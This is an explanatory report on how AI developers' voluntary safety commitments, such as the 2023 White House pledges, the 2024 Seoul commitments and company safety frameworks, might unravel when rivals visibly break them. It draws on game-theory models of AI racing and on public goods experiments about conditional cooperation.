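# How visible defectors erode voluntary safety commitments among AI developers

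## What AI developers have promised and what counts as breaking a promise

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made public promises about safety, some jointly at the invitation of governments and others in their own policies. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law required the developer to make. Typical commitments cover how a developer tests a model before release, how it protects the model against theft and misuse, and when it would withhold the model.

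Developers have since loosened some of these promises. Iowa Public Radio, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. One possible explanation is that when a developer gets ahead by breaking a promise, its rivals see less reason to keep theirs. If each defection leads more developers to defect, the commitments unravel. There are other possible explanations, for example that safeguards may have become more expensive as models improved. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the developers promised and what would count as breaking it.

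### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet from that day survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the companies undertook to:

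1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with biological weapons or hacking and the capacity of a model to copy itself;
2. work towards sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
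4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance through prizes;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report with every significant new release, covering the safety tests, the model's limitations and its effects on society;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

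Some of these promises are much easier to catch a company breaking than others. Anyone who looks on release day can see that a report is missing. Poor protection of model weights can stay hidden until somebody steals them, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise about climate change. The reporting promise therefore matters most for studying visible defection.

The companies also kept the scope narrow. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could refer to that month, in which case most leading models since then are covered, or to the day of a model's release, in which case a company that only catches up with the leader does not have to issue a report. A company accused of breaking its promise can choose the reading that suits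 it.

Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. On a strict reading of the commitments, a company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its word. Ee and O'Brien also thought it unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation.

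The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability), the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

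### The Seoul commitments of 2024

By then many of the same companies had promised much more. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, published as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI brought the number to twenty in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported their signatures on the Friday before the follow-up summit opened in Paris.

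The Seoul signatories affirmed all eight practices on the White House list, so xAI and Mistral, which had never joined the American scheme, now endorsed public reporting too. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. Each signatory would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks became intolerable, and explain what it would do when a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

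That last promise is a pause commitment. It ties release to test results, which fills the gap that Ee and O'Brien found. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so the same promise can require quite different things of two companies. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly gave their reasons. This reservation covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the pause commitment in the fourth, so a signatory that openly rewrites its pause commitment can argue that it has stayed within the Seoul terms.

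### How a safety framework works

The idea of a safety framework slightly predates the Seoul summit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create urgency. If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model with a certain capability until certain protections exist, it has a strong reason to build them quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "if-then commitments" for such rules, under which a developer applies a safeguard if a model reaches a threshold.

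OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how a safety commitment works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. At High, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

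On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited both Astra and a test that summer in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

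OpenAI kept testing Astra in the meantime. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company's new safeguards were sufficient. For example, in a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

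A framework can delay a flagship product, at least for some weeks. But OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Under its framework, an internal group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A rival could see the delay and the release, but it would have had more trouble telling whether OpenAI had followed the words "halt further development", since OpenAI let work continue where that work met the stricter controls.

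Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, including the pause commitment, but not all of their frameworks set conditions for pausing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's had neither.

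Developers usually publish a model's test results, risks and safeguards in a system card, which some call a model card. Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline such as the models rivals have already released. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

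Law has begun to require some of what developers had promised voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so a developer that ignores its framework breaks the law as well as a promise. OpenAI (2026) now keeps a separate document for such legal duties and uses the Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond them. Developers are still making voluntary commitments as well. Six signed a new one in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

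### Four ways of departing from a promise

Critics say that a company "broke its pledge" in at least four situations: it missed a deadline, breached a promise that was still in force, formally revised the promise, or never made the promise. Rivals deciding whether to keep their own promises learn something different in each case.

The Seoul signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and several missed the deadline. In March 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By December, Nvidia had published one, but METR still listed the other six. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, neither of which was quite what they had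 promised. Lateness alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Nvidia, which did eventually publish, had signed only days before the deadline. The longer a signatory goes without publishing, the harder it is to tell whether its framework is late or abandoned, but a delay of a few months gives rivals little reason to change course.

Some promises apply to every model release, which makes a breach easy to see. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. If it released such a model without them, rivals would know the same day. It is harder to tell whether developers broke a promise made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not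 yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. If the report was right, those three had received credit for the promise for five months without keeping it, and a rival that let the testers in would have reason to feel foolish. But the news came from journalists rather than a monitor, and the three may have been negotiating slowly rather than refusing.

A defector is a developer that breaks a commitment. A defector is visible if rivals can observe the breach and any gain from it. Breaches of standing promises are the clearest examples, and they matter most for the theory that defection spreads.

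A formal revision is an announced change that weakens a commitment, as distinct from breaking it while it is in force. Not every new version of a framework qualifies, since a new version can also tighten a policy or merely tidy it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. The major revision that Anthropic (2026) announced in February set off debate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI expressed concern that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. Both points seem right to some degree. A company that revises openly has not deceived anyone, and rivals learn its reasons along with the change, but they also learn that a promise lasts only as long as the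 company is willing to bear it. Because a revision is public, every rival sees it, unlike a quiet breach. A count of broken promises will miss such revisions, because a company that lowers its standard in January and meets the lower one in March has not broken a promise.

A company that never made a commitment is a non-member and cannot break it. The same company can be a member of one commitment and a non-member of another. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but it is absent from the signatories that Bengio and colleagues list, as of December 2025, for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its absence showed the signatories that a large competitor would not take on the burden of following the code, although the Act itself still applied. They could not infer from it whether their fellow signatories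 would keep their word.

Joining a voluntary scheme can reveal something about a developer. If a promise is too demanding for careless developers to make, making it is a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality, in this case care, because developers without it would find the act too burdensome. If joining demands almost nothing, the scheme risks adverse selection, which means attracting the developers that perform worst. The White House commitments look closer to the second case because they are narrow in scope and have no auditor. The pause commitment made in Seoul would be expensive for any company that had to honour it, but it cost nothing to sign in May 2024.

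### From one breach to many

The theory that visible defectors erode everyone's commitments can now take a more exact form, as a chain of five events:

1. A developer breaches a voluntary commitment that is still in force.
2. Its rivals see the breach.
3. The defector appears to gain from it, for instance by releasing sooner or spending less.
4. The rivals come to expect more breaches, by the same developer or by others.
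5. The rivals weaken their own commitments, by formal revision or by a breach of their own.

Two ideas from the study of cooperation, free riding and conditional cooperation, explain why one defection might lead to another. The defector gains by free riding. It benefits from others' restraint, for example through public trust in AI or the absence of a disaster, without restraining itself. Its rivals respond because many people, and perhaps many firms, are conditional cooperators, willing to cooperate as long as enough others do. If a rival then visibly breaches its own commitment by weakening it, the sequence can start again with fewer members still holding firm. Commitments would unravel only after several such rounds, so a single imitator would weaken them without causing a collapse.

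The chain fails if any link does. For illustration, if each of the four events after the breach had an 80% chance of following from the one before it, the whole sequence would occur about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The links also require different evidence. Release dates and system cards can establish many breaches and, because they are public, can also establish that rivals could have known. Sales, investment and market position help show whether a defector gained, but the chain depends on what rivals believed about the gain, which may differ from the actual gain. Expectations are the hardest to observe. The usual substitutes are the reasons companies give in public, but a company that already wants to drop an expensive safeguard has a strong incentive to blame its competitors.

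The final event, a weakened commitment, is the easiest to document but also the easiest to misread. A company may loosen its policy because its models have reached thresholds that once seemed remote, and a promise that used to be free now costs money. Or it may have decided that the tests behind its thresholds do not work. Timing helps a little in identifying reactions to another developer's breach, since they must come after it. It also matters which competitor the company was reacting to. A developer that lowers its safeguards to keep up with a company that never signed the commitments is responding to competition, and might have done the same if every signatory had kept its word.

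## Why a promise can stop paying once rivals break it

A developer that sees a rival break a safety commitment has a reason to weaken its own only if keeping it has become less worthwhile. That depends on the benefits and drawbacks of restraint for the developer, and on how both change as rivals drop out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several models of this, some of them about AI.

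### Dilemma or assurance

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking its promise whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. In an assurance game, each side does best by matching the other, whether that means keeping the promise or breaking it. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would break its promise even if it were certain that every rival would keep theirs, so learning of a rival's breach doesn't change its choice. A developer in an assurance game would keep its promise if it had that certainty, but might break it after learning of a breach. Defection can therefore spread only if at least some developers are in something like an assurance game.

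Either game can arise in the race that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled. Two teams work through about 100 steps towards a prize of 10,000. A safe team pays 1 per step for its precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. The teams also share a market income of 4 per step in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and teams that finish together split it, but an unsafe team may lose everything in a disaster. Their formulas give these payoffs per step:

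| Team's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 50% chance of disaster | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| Unsafe, 70% chance of disaster | 45.7 | 23.1 |

When the chance of disaster is 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe teams earn 38.5 each while two safe teams earn 51 each. At 70%, it is an assurance game, in which a team earns more by matching its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. The game changes from the first type to the second at a risk of about two thirds.

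An AI developer's incentive to keep a safety promise after rivals break it depends partly on how much of the damage from an unsafe model would fall on that developer, through lawsuits, lost customers or a disaster that stops its business. It also depends on how much time the developer would gain by skipping a safeguard, and whether the lead would last. OpenAI's pause of two weeks or more in August 2026 gives a rough idea of the delay involved. A third factor is whether the safeguard does any good when rivals lack it. If a careless competitor would cause the same disaster a month later, a developer's own restraint achieves very little.

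In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

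The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. The effective hazard determines which of these is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race from that point.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
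- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of the paper's illustrations, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The range between them works like an assurance game, in which both firms earn more if both pace, but neither can secure that gain alone. In the same illustration, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never stops racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

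Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma with each other. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else, whose losses are not counted in the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses into account. Patience and faster progress in safety research also favour pacing. Faster safety research helps partly because a firm that keeps level with safety then gives up less growth.

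### A chain among six developers

These models have two firms, and unravelling needs more. Suppose that six developers, A to F, have made the same promise. Keeping it brings each developer a safety benefit of 4 and a reputation worth *r*, and costs 10. Every rival that has broken the promise takes away another 2, because that rival can now release sooner or charge less. If *m* rivals have broken it, the advantage of keeping over breaking is

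4 + *r* − 10 − 2*m*.

The developers differ only in how much their reputation is worth to them.

| Developer | *r* | Advantage while nobody has broken the promise | Breaks once this many rivals have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| F | 17 | 11 | never |

A breaks its promise first. This lowers B's advantage from keeping its promise from 1 to −1, so B breaks its promise too, followed by C, D and E in turn. F keeps its promise because it still has an advantage of 1 after all five rivals have broken theirs. At the start, five of the six developers preferred to keep their promises. Since A would break its promise and F would keep its promise whatever the others did, how far the breach spreads depends entirely on B, C, D and E.

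If B's *r* is 9 instead of 7, B still has an advantage of 1 after A's breach, so B stays, and so does everyone else. One developer defects instead of five, although the average value of reputation rises only from 10.3 to 10.7. If F's *r* also falls from 17 to 15, the average is the same as in the first group, and still only A defects.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds for rioting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots. A newspaper, he suggested, would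 report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Similarly, if five of six developers drop a promise, some of those five may have meant it when they made it.

The effect does not depend on such evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation grew towards 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, but just beyond 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100.

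A group that cares less about its reputation can even keep the promise better for a while. If all six developers had an *r* of 7, each would have an advantage of 1 in keeping the promise, and none would break it. But if one company broke it by mistake, such as by failing to publish a safety report on time, the advantage would immediately fall below zero for the other five.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds such chance events to Granovetter's model by letting people sometimes act before their threshold is reached or hold back after it. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, only about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness, all of them did within about 25 rounds. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict, with a standard error of 21 percentage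 points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 without the randomness. There are about ten leading AI developers or fewer, so even someone who knew their incentives fairly well could not confidently predict whether one breach would lead to others.

Threshold models fail when people are not reacting to each other. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. A shared outside change can affect the six developers in the same way. If the 2*m* term is removed, so that no developer cares what rivals do, and the cost of the promise rises from 10 to 18, then A, B, C, D and E break it and F keeps it. The chain produced the same result, so an observer cannot tell from the final tally alone whether the developers were reacting to each other or to a higher cost.

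### What rivals can see

Defection spreads among developers when they can see a rival break its commitment, but they can then also punish that rival, and the prospect of punishment may prevent the breach.

Free riding is attractive because a developer benefits when its rivals keep their promises, whether or not it keeps its own. In this example, the benefit is 3 for each rival that keeps its promise. It doesn't change what a developer gains or loses by keeping its own promise, so the chain runs as before. If everyone keeps the promise, A gets 15 from its five rivals and loses 1 on its own promise, which leaves 14. If A breaks the promise in secret, it gets 15. If A breaks it openly and the chain runs, only F still keeps the promise and A gets 3. A company that foresaw this would keep its promise rather than break it openly.

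When B's *r* is 9, the chain stops after A, so A can break its promise openly and still collect 15. This change limits the damage, but it also removes A's reason for holding back. Rivals deter a defector only if they would react and the defector believes they would. If B also looked ahead, it might keep its own promise to avoid setting off C, and then A would have little to fear.

Secret breaches are harder to deter, but rivals may see indirect signs of them. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Cartels harm customers and safety promises should help them, but the members of both need a way to hold each other to the deal. In the model, no firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which drops if a firm overproduces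 but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then cooperate again.

This works if the extra profit from producing a little more does not exceed the expected loss from making a price war more likely. In that case nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand was the cause, but they go through with the price war because cheating would become profitable if they did not.

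When a competitor releases a strong model surprisingly early, an AI developer may not be able to tell whether the competitor skipped safety tests or had a good idea. If developers loosened their safeguards after every such surprise, they would go through periods of weak safety even when none of them had defected, so a general loosening is poor evidence that somebody cheated. If they never reacted, a developer could secretly break its commitments without consequence. A lack of retaliation also doesn't show that there is no threat of it. Green and Porter point out that in earlier cartel models, firms could detect cheating so reliably that nobody cheated and the punishment never took place.

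The comparison with cartels is limited because Green and Porter assumed a stable industry, which AI is not, and firms that cannot single out a suspect for punishment. AI developers can do so, for instance by no longer sharing information about risks with the suspect, although that would make everyone less safe. A cartel can also restore its prices after a price war, but a developer cannot take back the weights of an unsafe model once it has published them.

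So far, better information has helped rivals enforce a promise, but it can also make a race more dangerous, according to a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

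If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Lowering its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also raises the risk of disaster by *ε*/*n*. Teams therefore choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. For two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, safety is complete and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's.

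A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its safety just far enough to stay ahead, and in a tight race that means cutting nearly all of it. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak. More competitors also increase the risk, which rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, however, when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams and both enmity (*e*) and the importance of capability (*µ*) at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

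This is consistent with the argument that visibility protects promises, because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. They cannot respond to each other, so a team can use information only to judge how much safety it can give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, and hidden progress makes restraint harder. In one version, a firm keeps each new AI model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and the rival sees it only then. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead during that time, which it keeps after the rival finds out.

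The gain from cheating can be calculated from their formulas. With the earlier values (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and an assumed constant risk of 0.75 above the safety threshold, a firm gets 0.40 relative to its starting profit if both firms pace themselves and 0.36 if both race. If it races while its rival keeps pacing and never finds out, it gets 0.44. Cheating is unprofitable if the rival detects it immediately, because both firms then race. It becomes profitable if detection takes longer than about 0.27 of the model's unit of time. Secrecy can thus turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, which is why Fudenberg and Koh see value in an evaluator such as METR working inside the companies and tracking models before release.

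Whether transparency helps therefore depends on what rivals learn and whether they still have time to act on it. An inspector could report whether a company had carried out its promised tests, but not how strong its models were. Rivals would then know whom to punish without learning how close the race was. This wouldn't work for a promise to slow down, because reporting whether a developer had kept it would also reveal information about the developer's speed of progress.

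### Pledges with penalties

Han and colleagues used their race to find out whether teams can escape the dilemma by making pledges. Before a race, each of the two teams can offer to be safe throughout, at a small cost per step. The pledge takes effect only if both offer. A team can follow one of five strategies:

1. It pledges and keeps its word if the other team pledges too. Otherwise it is unsafe. It never punishes a cheat.
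2. It refuses to pledge but is always safe.
3. It pledges and then cheats.
4. It refuses to pledge and is openly unsafe.
5. It behaves like a team with the first strategy, but it also punishes any partner that breaks a pledge.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the team that punishes it. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats, so the fifth strategy drops out. Teams meet in pairs within a population of 100. They tend to copy strategies that do well, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random. The model then calculates how common each strategy is in the long run.

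At the speeds used above, and without pledges or penalties, when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, but copying leads most teams to be unsafe. This happens even at 70%, where safety is the best reply to a safe rival, because a safe team gets almost nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team gets at least 23.1 against any rival.

Pledges help in this range. If punishing is effective and sets the punisher back little, teams that pledge and punish come to dominate part of it, and at higher risks most teams are safe without pledging. Pledges also do better than punishment alone when punishment is less effective. Teams that pledge are unsafe towards anyone who refuses, so a team cannot refuse and then take advantage of a partner's caution. At low risks, teams that openly decline to pledge prevail and go unpunished. Han and colleagues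 count this as a success, because penalizing every unsafe team would have suppressed risk-taking that leaves the teams better off. But in their model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk. If outsiders would suffer too, it is hard to call a 30% chance of disaster desirable.

Pledges work less well when penalties are weak. If punishing a violator slows the punisher just as much, teams that pledge and then cheat can survive in the population. When an institution does the punishing, halving the penalty makes pledges less effective in the dilemma range. Han and colleagues stress that participants need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest that a mark against a violator's public reputation might work.

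The word "voluntary" in the paper's title refers to joining, since teams that have joined face sanctions if they break their promise. The White House and Seoul commitments had no comparable penalty, so a defector risked mainly its reputation. In the table, a team that cheats an honest partner without any sanction gets 76.2, compared with 51 for keeping its word. Signatories in Seoul also had less protection than teams in the model, because their promises took effect whether or not every competitor had signed. The model therefore supports voluntary pledges with reliable penalties, which go well beyond what developers agreed to in 2023 and 2024.

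### Where the models are weakest

The teams in Han and colleagues' race are identical, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can differ only in their progress. Real developers also differ in size, and a breach by the market leader probably puts more pressure on the rest than one by a small company. Granovetter allowed for unequal influence by giving friends twice the weight of strangers. A person with a threshold of 50% might then join a riot that only 48 of 100 people had joined, if 15 of that person's 20 friends were among them.

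The same adjustment undoes the repair to the six-developer chain. If B's *r* is 9, the chain normally stops after A. But if A is the market leader and its breach counts double, the advantage falls to −1 for both B and C, which also has an *r* of 9, and they break their promises. D and E follow, and this time F does too, with an advantage of −1. All six have defected, although B is more committed than in the original chain. Strict membership terms might have kept A from signing, but the others would still have had to compete with it.

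Another weak assumption is that everyone knows the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how fast the danger grows and where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about both. With the numbers used above, a firm that put the risk at 0.4 would expect to earn more by racing, whatever its rival did, while a firm that put it at 0.75 would willingly hold back if it could rely on its rival to do the same. If these two firms were rivals, the more optimistic one would race and the other would speed up to match it.

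Thresholds are just as uncertain, because companies do not publish how many defections they would tolerate. Granovetter reported that David Dozier tried to estimate thresholds from records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier fitted equations to 18 villages and used them to predict the other five. The threshold model beat standard methods only when the equations explained more than about half of the variation in individual thresholds, and nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

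Each breach could make the promise easier to keep for the remaining developers, because a reputation for safety might be worth more when fewer companies have one, for instance to a bank choosing a supplier. The example assumes the opposite. If each breach raised *r* by more than 1 for the remaining developers, B would keep the promise after A's breach and the chain would end there. These models cannot show whether companies and people actually follow defectors, which requires experiments and records of behaviour.

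Finally, Han and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues both describe a race for a single prize, but several AI companies sell competing models at the same time, so coming second is evidently worth something. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) summarises a model by Tan in which the value of coming second matters a great deal. Two firms decide when to release a powerful AI, and under some conditions each rushes to be first even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the winner takes everything, any expected damage creates these conditions. Now suppose that the runner-up gets a share of the value, and that a release costs 1 and has a 90% chance of being safe. Firms can fall into this trap once a disaster would cost them more than 1.25 if the runner-up's share is 10%, or more than 20 if it is 40%.

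If coming second were still worthwhile, restraint would also cost less, because a developer that took time for safety tests would lose some sales rather than the whole market. In the six-developer example, if the cost of the promise falls from 10 to 8, A is better off by 1 keeping it, so A doesn't commit the first breach that leads the others to follow.

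## What people and firms do after seeing others break a rule

In the six-developer example, four companies kept their promise only while enough others kept theirs. Economists test whether real people behave this way with the public goods game, in which each member of a group receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and shares it equally, so members who gave nothing get as much from it as those who gave everything.

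### Why groups of willing people stop cooperating

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed to a shared fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6. Each member ended with 20 tokens if all four kept everything and 32 if all four contributed everything. If one member kept everything while the other three contributed everything, the free rider ended with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

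People may match others' generosity only to build a good reputation for later rounds. To rule out this motive, the experimenters ran the game once. Each student filled in a 21-row table with how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group whose table counted for real money, so students had a reason to fill it in honestly.

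Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, gave nothing, however much others gave. Another six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and three fit none of these patterns. Altruism alone would not explain the conditional cooperators. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, theories in which people give out of altruism, or because giving feels good, predict the same contribution however much others give.

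Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched the others' average contribution. Most of the rest gave somewhat less, and 11.9% of the entries in this group's tables were above the average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias" and suspected that it would make contributions spiral downwards if the game continued.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this with 140 new students. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders, similar to the earlier results. Companies are not random draws from this population, but if they were, a group of six would have a 79% chance of including at least one free rider, and the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments would almost certainly include one.

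The same students also played ten rounds of the ordinary game in groups that changed every round. Before learning the result of each round, they guessed how much the other three would give and earned extra money for accurate guesses. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 per round, with declines in all six sessions.

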